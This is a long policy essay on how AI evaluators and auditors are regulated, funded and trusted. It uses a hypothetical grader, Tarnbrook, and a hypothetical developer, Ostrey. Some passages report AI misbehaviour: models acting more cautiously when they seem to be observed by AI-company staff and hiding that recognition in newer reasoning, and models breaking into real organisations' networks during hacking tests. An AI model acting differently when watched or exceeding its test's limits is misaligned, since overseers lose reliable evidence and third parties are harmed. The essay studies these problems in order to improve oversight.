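An AB 1405 audit report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must cover the audit's scope, results and evidence, and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The public register will mostly contain information about the auditor, such as its certifications and the standards it follows. Readers will learn who audited Ostrey only if Ostrey or the auditor tells them.

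Illinois requires more disclosure. According to Carahsoft, a summary and a redacted version of each audit report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the audit. The redactions will affect how much readers learn.

SB 813 requires each verification organisation to report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The organisation may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from any published version, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. This rule is better than the one METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI in July, but it applies to the organisation's annual report, not to its audits of particular companies.

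An auditor that breaks AB 1405 can be removed from the register after a warning and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The agency can also refer the case to the attorney general. The law itself sets no fine, but a firm that lost its registration could no longer do covered audits. That may worry a specialist auditor more than a fine would, whereas Tarnbrook could still sell filters.

Illinois requires the developer to arrange an audit, so the penalties presumably fall on the developer too. The maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens have no right to sue, so much will depend on whether that office is willing to question an auditor's independence.

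AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees who report the auditor's misconduct to the authorities, but it doesn't protect a developer's staff who talk to an auditor. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report only to outside evaluators. The act would therefore probably do little for the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October if they made disclosures only to evaluators.

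A favourable audit can also help a developer in court. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved organisation had certified its model. Someone harmed by the model would have had to overcome that presumption in court. Under the final law, an audit that follows the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A lenient auditor is therefore less valuable to a developer than it would have been under the early version.

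### The EU's plan to score evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, the Code calls for independent outside evaluation before release. It makes exceptions for models similar to others already shown to be safe, and for developers that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

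After release, developers should also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including ones with few safety restrictions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They should publish how they select these evaluators and not retaliate against anyone who tests a model in good faith. They may ask evaluators to delay publication, normally by no more than 30 business days. No American rule in the table protects evaluators this much, though the Code still lets developers choose who gets access.

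In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss how to decide which evaluators are independent. The following month, the AI Office showed people from 19 organisations a plan for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. A report on the meeting appeared in October, along with the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office wants evaluators to be free from "managerial, financial or operational influence" by the developer. Participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence, and the Office says its views may change.

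A score allows finer distinctions than a pass-fail rule. The AI Office could treat an evaluator that earns 2% of its income from Ostrey differently from one that earns 25%. But as with any ranking, the Office would have to choose the weights, and a high weight on qualifications could put Tarnbrook ahead of a less experienced but more independent university group. A minimum score for independence would prevent Tarnbrook's expertise from making up for its conflict.

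The AI Office has power over developers rather than evaluators. Since August 2026, it has had enforcement powers for general-purpose models, and a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on these models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If developers expect the Office to discount evidence from low-scoring evaluators, they have a reason to hire higher-scoring ones.

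AI companies and evaluators have helped shape the rules that will affect them. The AI Office chose its workshop participants partly for their experience as evaluators. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. Illinois lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audits after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Capitol News Illinois. Regulators need this expertise, and competing companies may watch each other. But developers share an interest in cheap, narrow audits, and evaluators in criteria they already meet.

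### Do these rules reach a public ranking?

Tarnbrook publishes its ranking of twenty models on its own initiative. AB 1405 defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system on another party's behalf, and covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Tarnbrook's ranking, made for its own website, meets neither condition. Tarnbrook also doesn't need to seek designation under SB 813. The Illinois law applies to developers and the auditors they hire. The AI Office would have reason to assess Tarnbrook only if a developer offered Tarnbrook's results as an outside evaluation.

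The same reasoning applies to Arena, Artificial Analysis and Cisco's leaderboard. A firm that would be too conflicted to audit Ostrey in California may still publish a grade for Ostrey's model, and more people will probably see the grade than would read the audit.

Tarnbrook could come closer to being covered by the law if Ostrey used the ranking in its compliance work. Suppose Ostrey commits in its safety framework not to release any model that scores below 75 with Tarnbrook, and pays for a private test before each launch. California law requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, so the test would become part of how Ostrey complies. It is debatable whether the test would also be an audit of "internal controls", since Tarnbrook would be testing the model and not Ostrey's procedures.

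Since July 2026, firms that publish or sell ESG ratings in the EU have generally needed authorisation from the EU's securities regulator, whether or not the rated company asked for a rating. The rules also broadly prevent these firms from selling consulting. A similar law for AI scores would apply directly to Tarnbrook.

### Consumer law and paid rankings

Until such a law exists, companies that publish rankings must follow the ordinary rules against misleading customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices and, since October 2024, a rule on reviews and testimonials. Among other things, the rule bars a business from passing off a website or organisation it controls as a source of independent reviews of a category that includes its own products. Each knowing violation can cost the business more than $50,000, and it may commit many at once.

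This provision would apply to Ostrey if it secretly owned a site that published a supposedly independent ranking of AI models. It probably wouldn't apply to Tarnbrook, which ranks models but sells monitors and filters, unless Tarnbrook published a supposedly independent ranking of filters that included its own.

Real platforms mostly seem to fall outside the provision as well. Cisco puts its own name on its leaderboard. Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, so it isn't clear that Meta controls the company under the rule. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo would matter only if Promptfoo published a ranking and presented it as independent of its owner.

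The FTC's general ban on deception is broader, as its case against LendEDU shows. LendEDU ran a website that compared student loans, credit cards and other financial products, and told visitors that its information was objective and unbiased. The FTC alleged that it sold higher ratings and positions to the companies it ranked. LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000.

LendEDU allegedly sold positions in its rankings, which is much cruder than anything Tarnbrook would need to do to favor Ostrey. Tarnbrook could sell Ostrey a monitor and then choose tests on which Ostrey does well, without selling it a position. The FTC would have to show that Tarnbrook misled reasonable customers about something that affected their decisions. An undisclosed contract worth a quarter of Tarnbrook's income might qualify, especially if Tarnbrook advertised its ranking as independent.

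| What happens | Rule on controlled review sites | General ban on deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrey secretly owns an "independent" model ranking | Applies | Applies |
| Tarnbrook includes its own filter in an "independent" ranking of filters | Applies | Applies |
| Tarnbrook sells places in its model ranking and denies it | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| Tarnbrook claims independence and hides the monitor contract | Probably doesn't apply | May apply |
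| Tarnbrook discloses the contract and chooses tests that suit Ostrey | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

The last row is the most relevant to existing AI rankings, because their owners can influence the results through defensible choices. Consumer law can punish a false claim of independence, but it doesn't require a ranking to be independent. A vendor can lower its legal risk by disclosing its clients and dropping the word "independent" from its website. Readers would be better informed, but the vendor's incentives wouldn't change.

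A competitor can sometimes sue when the FTC doesn't act. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), a supplement maker alleged that the publisher of a guide that called itself independent had taken large payments from a rival company and given that company top ratings. A federal appeals court treated the ratings as opinions, which are hard to challenge as false advertising, but revived the lawsuit over the claims of independence. A developer with a low score could try the same argument against Tarnbrook. The developer would have more money for lawyers than most consumers do, and a strong interest in finding out who Tarnbrook's clients are.

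## When can a commercial score count as evidence for a regulator or the public?

The new laws don't cover Tarnbrook's ranking, but a regulator, a journalist, a judge or a hospital choosing a model can still read it. How much weight they should give it depends on what they use it for. A score that justifies a phone call to Ostrey may be far too weak to show that Ostrey has kept its promises.

### Four uses, and what each one requires

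Scores can serve as evidence in at least four ways:

- A regulator sees that Ostrey's model resisted only 60% of jailbreaks and asks Ostrey why. The score is a prompt for inquiry.
- The regulator already has complaints about the model and uses the score to support them.
- Ostrey offers the score as proof that it complies with a rule or with its own safety framework.
- The public uses the ranking to compare products.

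No law sets out what a score must show for each use, but these requirements seem reasonable.

| | Prompt for inquiry | Support for other evidence | Proof of compliance | Public comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures what it claims | Plausible link to the concern | People have checked a sample of the labels | Test matches the wording of the rule | Test is equally suitable for every model |
| Error range | Number of tests | Range for the score | Whole range clears the threshold | Range for the gap between models |
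| Model version and date | Stated | Same version as in the other evidence | Version and settings that customers get | Comparable versions, tested at about the same time |
| Repeat by someone else | Not needed | Useful | Needed | Needed, for a sample of all the models |
| Ties | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed and within limits | Disclosed for every developer, and within limits |

Weak evidence can be enough to prompt an inquiry, because a false lead wastes only some staff time. The greater danger is that a lenient score prompts no inquiry, so a regulator shouldn't treat a vendor's good score as a reason not to investigate.

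Using a score to support other evidence is harder. Suppose a regulator thinks, based on complaints, that there is a 50% chance that Ostrey's model has a serious flaw, and Tarnbrook then gives the model a low grade. If Tarnbrook gives low grades to 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, the chance rises to 80%. If its filter business leads it to give low grades to half of sound models instead, the chance rises only to about 62%. The grade would add even less if the complaints came from Tarnbrook's monitor.

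A public comparison needs the most support because it makes so many claims. A ranking of 20 models contains 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally safe and Tarnbrook tested each pair at the usual 5% level, it would expect to find nine or ten false differences. Readers of a ranking also have only what Tarnbrook publishes, whereas a regulator can often ask for its records before relying on a score as proof of compliance. Some people would still demand more support for proof of compliance, since a wrong finding there can let a dangerous model onto the market.

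### Does the score measure what it claims to measure?

The closest thing to official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that includes nine countries and the European Union. Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to explain why the test measures it. It also tells them to compare an LLM judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample, and to record the model's version, its settings and the company that runs it, because the same model may have materially different abilities when different companies run it.

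The guide warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, counting refusals is easier than judging whether a model gives sound advice to someone in distress, so a dashboard may show a precise figure for refusals and nothing on advice.

However, the guide is mainly about capability, meaning how well a model performs a task. It excludes jailbreak tests, automated refusal tests, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which together cover all three parts of Tarnbrook's ranking. Much of the advice would still improve the ranking, but Tarnbrook couldn't cite the guide as an endorsement of its methods.

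*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a dashboard that measured the wrong things. The US Department of Homeland Security reported that a system for picking out travellers and cargo for inspection had beaten its target on every measure. The measures included the time the system was running, the number of shipments examined and the value of the drugs seized, but none covered accuracy or false positives.

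A test can also be accurate without showing what a buyer needs to know. Ho and Martin helped run a randomised trial of an AI tool for staff who handle unemployment claims in Colorado. Staff liked the tool, and results looked better than in earlier years, but the trial did not find the time savings the team had expected. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmarks, attack tests and audits lack a control group, so they can't show what difference a product makes. If Tarnbrook says its filter halves harmful answers, a regulator should ask what happened to similar traffic without the filter.

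Models may also behave differently under test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a Transluce experiment that kept the tasks the same but changed who appeared to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect.

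Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign of being watched. Tarnbrook's monitor can do that, which gives it an advantage over a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced, because sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

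### What published scores leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined how much information accompanies the scores already in circulation. They reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation and interviewed 12 people who produce or use results, and from these they drew up a list of what a report should contain. They then collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, mostly from existing databases and leaderboards. Software matched up different names for the same model and checked four things:

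- whether the record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test
- how fully it documented the benchmark
- whether the developer or someone else had reported the result
- whether results from different sources agreed

The study counted 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. The records for 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting, most often the limit on answer length or the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records for these cases contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' contained none. Outside scorers such as Tarnbrook therefore seem to document their work better than developers do, though still poorly.

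In the study, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of those groups their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. A difference that large doesn't necessarily mean a score is wrong, because organisations may have used different settings, and the study applied the same threshold to tests of all sizes even though chance alone causes bigger differences on small ones.

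The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended information, equivalent to three items out of 28. This figure may be too low, because the study matched detailed records to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. For the rest, the creators may have published information that the study's sources didn't collect. The same caution applies to the missing settings.

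Even a correct score can mislead when people repeat it without saying exactly which test it came from. Reuel and colleagues trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a well-known mathematics test, to a result from Artificial Analysis on a version called MATH-500. Anyone who compared that score with another model's score on the full test would be comparing results on different sets of questions.

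### Can anyone repeat the test?

Vendors have good reasons to keep some of their methods private. If Tarnbrook published its 500 jailbreaks, criminals could use them and developers could train models to resist those particular prompts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network (another name for the International Network), proposes giving the public a description of the test and its limits, trusted bodies such as government institutes more sensitive material, and the developer the details it needs to fix any problems.

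Under that arrangement, a government institute could rerun Tarnbrook's private tests and tell the public whether it got the same result. Readers would have to trust the institute, but it would not be selling filters.

A contract can prevent a customer from repeating a vendor's test. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that was about to license an AI product when it noticed a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The vendor removed the clause after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been standard wording. The researchers want lawmakers to make such clauses unenforceable where public bodies use AI that affects people's rights or safety. US government guidance already tells federal agencies to buy AI on terms that allow independent evaluation, but a private hospital that buys Tarnbrook's filter has only the testing rights it negotiates.

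### Four levels of assurance

An audit deserves more confidence when the auditor has had more time and seen more evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make those differences clear. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
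|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some private information | Dangers that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; part of the model's internal workings, company records, interviews across departments | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
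| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also checks on hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

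The costs are loose estimates. When the proposal came out in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Its forecast was that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. Some contributors work for organisations that test or certify products, such as Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they could gain from demand for more thorough audits.

Tarnbrook's public ranking falls below AAL-1. Tarnbrook's staff usually test the product that any customer can buy, and they see no private information about how the developer made it. Testing all 20 models at AAL-1 would cost $6 million to $12 million, or between half and all of Tarnbrook's $12 million income.

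The private dashboard that Tarnbrook runs for Ostrey is harder to assign to an assurance level. It has continuous data on real use, which AAL-1 audits lack and higher levels require. But each level includes the requirements of the one below, and Tarnbrook hasn't read Ostrey's safety records or interviewed its staff. The dashboard is therefore better used as one of an auditor's sources than as a replacement for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want audits to combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring.

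Independence requirements also rise with each level. At AAL-1 the auditor makes standard disclosures. At AAL-2 it must also have a spread of clients and observe cooling-off periods, which would be difficult for a firm that earns a quarter of its income from Ostrey. At AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

### Three levels of access

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word precisely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest three access levels, each based on one of the standards the Code mentions.

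| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, including versions without safety training, plus the model's written reasoning | Standing instructions, topics left out of training, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also further training of the model, and the probabilities behind its choice of words | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
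| AL3 | Also the model's full internal workings | Also full internal reports and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

This is one interpretation of the Code, and the researchers based it on public information about what developers allow. Actual practice often falls short of this interpretation. For example, outside evaluators had about a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But with a longer test, the developer may change the model before releasing it.

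A typical commercial dashboard falls below AL1, in the category Charnock and colleagues call "no external access before deployment". Evaluators in this category can't warn anyone before release. The product's filters may also hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may keep evaluators from running enough tests.

This may not matter to a customer, who will use the same filtered product. Tarnbrook can fairly report that Ostrey's product refused 96% of harmful requests on a certain date, but it can't infer from that result that the model would be harmless if someone stole it and removed the filters. A regulator worried about theft needs a test with at least AL1 access.

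Early access can also make a comparison less fair. If Ostrey lets Tarnbrook test its new model for a month before release and a rival doesn't, Ostrey has time to fix what Tarnbrook finds. Its model may then be safer on release day, but part of its lead over the rival would come from practice on Tarnbrook's test.

### Who answers for the grader's own errors?

The security firm Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which developers test their models' hacking skills. In 2026 some of these networks had an open connection to the real internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems, generally because they treated those systems as part of the exercise.

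| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic begins to check its own tests |
| 23 and 24 July | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests and finds all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular informs the developers, by its own account |
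| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms a case involving Irregular, and OpenAI's case is also public |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| September | Google becomes the last of the four to disclose |

The dates for Anthropic come from Hamit (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six involved break-ins. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic, Irregular's client, discovered the first incident about three months after it happened; Irregular did not discover it.

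Irregular has described all the cases as one issue with its test environment. The firm declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, because its investigation was still under way (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Its account of 14 August explained the cause but did not give the total number of incidents (Blaze Media, 2026, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*). Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the account as heavy on "marketing spin".

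There can be good reasons for delay. Irregular may owe its clients confidentiality, and an early announcement could alert criminals to a weakness before the victims have fixed it. But the total number of cases wouldn't identify anyone. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the public instead learned about the cases from one developer at a time.

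Irregular wasn't solely responsible either. Anthropic described the cause as a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

The open connection might also have made the test scores too high, even in runs where the model attacked nobody. The International Network's guide warns that models may look up answers online, and advises evaluators to cut off the internet unless a test needs it. An evaluator that takes responsibility for its errors would list the scores that came from faulty tests and run those tests again.

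Regulators should know how a grader handles mistakes before they rely on its scores. Arena's public log of changes and corrections is a useful model. Brundage and colleagues propose an official body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. California will be able to remove auditors from its register, but nobody has that power over the publisher of a ranking.

Without outside pressure, a vendor may be reluctant to publish a correction. Suppose Tarnbrook discovers that its judge wrongly passed 20 of Ostrey's 500 answers to jailbreaks. Correcting the error lowers Ostrey's pass rate from 60% to 56% and its overall grade from 82 to 80.7. Few readers would notice if Tarnbrook left the old grade on its website, but Ostrey would see the correction, perhaps a month before it decides whether to renew its contract.

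### How useful is Tarnbrook's 82?

The AAIMES Network recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a competitor with 87 correct answers may not be better.

Tarnbrook ran more tests than that, with 1,000 harmful requests, 500 jailbreaks and 200 deception scenarios. With that many tests, the margin of error from chance on Ostrey's average grade of 82 is about two points either way. This margin assumes that the judge made no mistakes and that the prompts are a fair sample of what users might try. It also leaves out the choice of weights, which moves the grade by 5.5 points.

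The score is good enough to prompt an inquiry if Tarnbrook discloses the model version, the date and its contract with Ostrey. The separate figure of 60% for jailbreaks is more useful than the average because it gives a regulator something specific to ask Ostrey about.

For its score to support other evidence, Tarnbrook would also need to show that people had checked a sample of the judge's labels. It should say whether its monitor was on during the test. If it was, complaints from customers who don't use the monitor would be about a different system from the one tested.

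The score is too weak to prove compliance. Suppose Ostrey has promised in its safety framework not to release a model that scores below 75. With equal weights, the whole range of 80 to 84 is above that threshold. If jailbreaks count for half, the grade is 76.5 and the range is about 74 to 79, so Ostrey might have missed the threshold. The framework would have to fix the weights in advance. Even then, Ostrey might choose an easy threshold. Ho and colleagues describe how some US agencies that had to set their own performance goals learned to pick ones they could reliably meet.

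Tarnbrook would also have to report how many times Ostrey took the test. A model with a true score of 74 has about a 17% chance of reaching 75 on one attempt, but a 60% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts with fresh prompts.

The score is weakest as evidence when it is used to compare models publicly. The gap between Ostrey's 82 and a rival's 64 is much too large to be due to chance, but favouritism or Tarnbrook's monitor could still explain it, and nobody else has repeated the tests. Tarnbrook could fix much of this by testing every model without its own products and letting a government institute rerun a random sample, but it would still earn $3 million a year from one of the companies in the ranking.

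### Why disclosure doesn't tell readers how much to subtract

If Tarnbrook publishes its contract with Ostrey, readers will know to be cautious about Ostrey's grade, but not how much to adjust it or in which direction.

The same problem affects the regulator who used a low grade to support complaints. Once Tarnbrook discloses its filter business, the regulator has reason to think that Tarnbrook gives low grades to more than 20% of sound models. The disclosure is consistent with a true figure of 25%, which would put the chance that a model with a low grade has a serious flaw at 76%, and with a figure of 50%, which would put it at 62%.

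Subtracting the average inflation from every score can make an accurate score wrong. Suppose Tarnbrook and a competing vendor disclose similar contracts with developers. Tarnbrook grades its client's model honestly, and the competitor adds ten points to its own client's grade. Both models deserve 75, so the published grades are 75 and 85. Readers who take five points off each get 70 and 80. Both results are wrong, the inflated grade is still ahead, and the honest vendor gains nothing from its honesty.

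Scores with the same disclosure can also differ in how biased they are. In Baghai and Becker's study, Indian credit rating agencies favoured their consulting clients even though the agencies had to disclose the consulting income, and the bias seemed to be larger near important thresholds.

Disclosure still helps readers decide what to check. The AAIMES Network recommends it partly because it helps them judge whether they need further independent tests. Suppose a grader with no stake in either company runs new prompts of the same kinds and gives Ostrey 79 instead of Tarnbrook's 82. The three-point gap has a margin of error of about three points either way, so Tarnbrook's grade could be accurate or about six points too high. Narrowing the margin to one point would require both graders to run roughly nine times as many prompts, and the result would apply to only one of the 20 models in the ranking.

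## Who should own and pay for scoring platforms?

Tarnbrook has advantages over the organisations that might replace it. It can run its 1,700 tests on the day a model comes out, and its monitor gives it a continuous record of real use. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a charity that first has to raise a grant might still be waiting for the money when the next version arrives.

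There may not be enough other organisations to do the scoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Tarnbrook also gets its income from customers, so it doesn't need donors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support for independent assessments unpredictable and too small to sustain the field.

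### Can a vendor keep the job?

Tarnbrook could move its ranking work to a separate unit whose staff earn nothing from sales. The Indian credit rating agencies had similar barriers and still favoured their consulting clients, so a separate unit would probably help only a little.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a stronger kind of separation. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, Meta committed $130 million over six years to a trust it can't revoke, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early. Tarnbrook could fund its scoring unit the same way. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust, so Meta's influence may grow as the money runs down.

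If Tarnbrook were banned from selling to the developers it grades, it would lose $3 million a year from Ostrey. It would also lose its records of how Ostrey's agents behave, because those come through the monitor contract. That contract creates the worst conflict, but it also provides the data that makes Tarnbrook worth keeping. Tarnbrook would still have a motive to grade harshly, since the ban wouldn't cover the filters.

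Outside checks on a sample would cost much less. Tarnbrook runs 1,700 tests on each of 20 models, which produces 34,000 answers. At two minutes each, people could relabel a random fifth of them, or 6,800 answers, in about 230 hours. At $100 an hour, this would cost about $23,000, or 0.2% of Tarnbrook's income. Rerunning the tests would cost extra. The outside checker should also write some new tests, and Tarnbrook shouldn't choose the checker, because it could pick a lenient one.

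The main alternatives change who pays, who picks the grader, or both.

| Owner | Who chooses the grader | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Access and skill | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor itself, for a public ranking | Customers, including graded developers | No one, but a big client can leave | Skilled staff, live data from clients | Grades follow sales |
| Subscriber-funded rater | Readers | Readers | No single reader | Usually released products only | Too few readers pay |
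| Philanthropic nonprofit | Donors, plus the developer for unreleased models | Donors | Donors can stop paying, developers can end access | Often very skilled, access by invitation | Money or access runs out |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Developers | The fund, and developers can leave it | Whatever members allow | Members leave or steer it |
| Compulsory fund with random assignment | A draw among qualified graders | Developers, by law | The fund's overseer | Access by law, uneven skill | Too few qualified graders |
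| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government | Classified information, limited salaries | Politics and budget cuts |
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, or the government by revoking the licence | Depends on the licence terms | Leniency wins business |
| Insurer | The developer | The developer, through premiums | The developer | Can demand access as a condition of cover | Losses exceed what it can pay |

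### Charging the readers

A rater funded by subscriptions has little reason to please Ostrey. If 1,000 hospitals and banks pay $5,000 each, the rater earns $5 million, and each subscriber provides only 0.1% of it. Some subscribers may dislike a low grade for a model they have already bought, but none of them has much power to change it.

It's harder to make subscribers pay. Suppose a ranking costs $3 million a year to produce and brings in $5 million from subscriptions. If half the subscribers cancel and read the results for free in the press, income falls to $2.5 million and the rater loses money. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until around 1970, then began charging the companies they rated. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share ratings without paying.

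The rater could keep its scores behind a paywall, but then the public and most regulators wouldn't see them. It could also release them free after three months, but with a new model every two months, many scores would by then describe a version the developer had already replaced.

Subscriptions protect readers only if the rater has no other income from developers. Artificial Analysis, for example, has both subscription and developer income. Ownership can also create conflicts of interest, as it did for ESG raters after Moody's and S&P bought them.

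### Relying on donors

Donors can fund a public ranking, but they can have an interest in its subject even if they own no stake in a developer. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, promotes independent audits of AI companies. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), its donors include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up. Both could benefit if audits became common.

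AVERI has also taken money from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible, but METR now refuses donations from current employees. Fathom, which has also funded AVERI, says on its copy of Axios' *Bill spotlight* that its money comes from philanthropists and not from corporations, so that money may be free of developers' influence.

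A nonprofit with several large donors can survive losing one of them, but donations can't buy the developer's permission it needs to test an unreleased model.

### A pooled fund, with or without a draw

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. A $50 million contribution would pay for more than 80 of the most basic audits described earlier, at $600,000 each.

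Capital spending is an awkward basis for the fee. A developer that rents computing power may own few data centres and so would pay little, while the cloud company that built the ones it uses might pay a lot. A charge on all spending on computing, rented or owned, would be fairer.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring in the first members and money, with an independent nonprofit running the fund. They also want assessors to rotate between companies and to have a protected way to report interference. The Forum's report describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". If developers no longer chose the assessor but still chose the timing and depth of the assessment, the assessor might arrive too late or see too little.

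Developers can also leave a voluntary fund. If five developers pay $30 million each and one leaves after a bad result, the fund loses 20% of its income. Tarnbrook gets 25% of its income from Ostrey, so the fund would be only slightly less exposed to losing a developer than Tarnbrook is.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, following the example of the body that oversees American company auditors, which collects its fees by law. One public or private body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Evaluators would bid with a written test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but couldn't choose a replacement. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests,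 which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block.

The administrator would also pay for completed work without seeing the findings, so it couldn't reward a convenient result. All four researchers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and evaluators would gain from a fund like this.

Neither plan requires the random assignment that Gujarat used for its pollution auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would accept either rotation or competition. Suppose four evaluators qualify and one is lenient. If Ostrey chooses, it can have the lenient one every year, while a random draw would give it a one-in-four chance each year. If the rules also forbid using the same evaluator two years running, a strict one will always follow the lenient one and may find what it missed, which gives the lenient evaluator a reason to be careful.

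A draw works badly when the evaluators have different skills, because an expert on hacking may know nothing about viruses. The administrator could draw only from those qualified for the test, but the draw makes no difference if only one evaluator qualifies.

### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't need Ostrey's money, can use classified information, and may have the legal power to see Ostrey's models. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, list security and independence among its strengths and cost among its weaknesses. They also warn that if one institute does everything, a budget cut could make the whole system fail. Kalkar and colleagues add that political changes and salary caps can weaken a public body.

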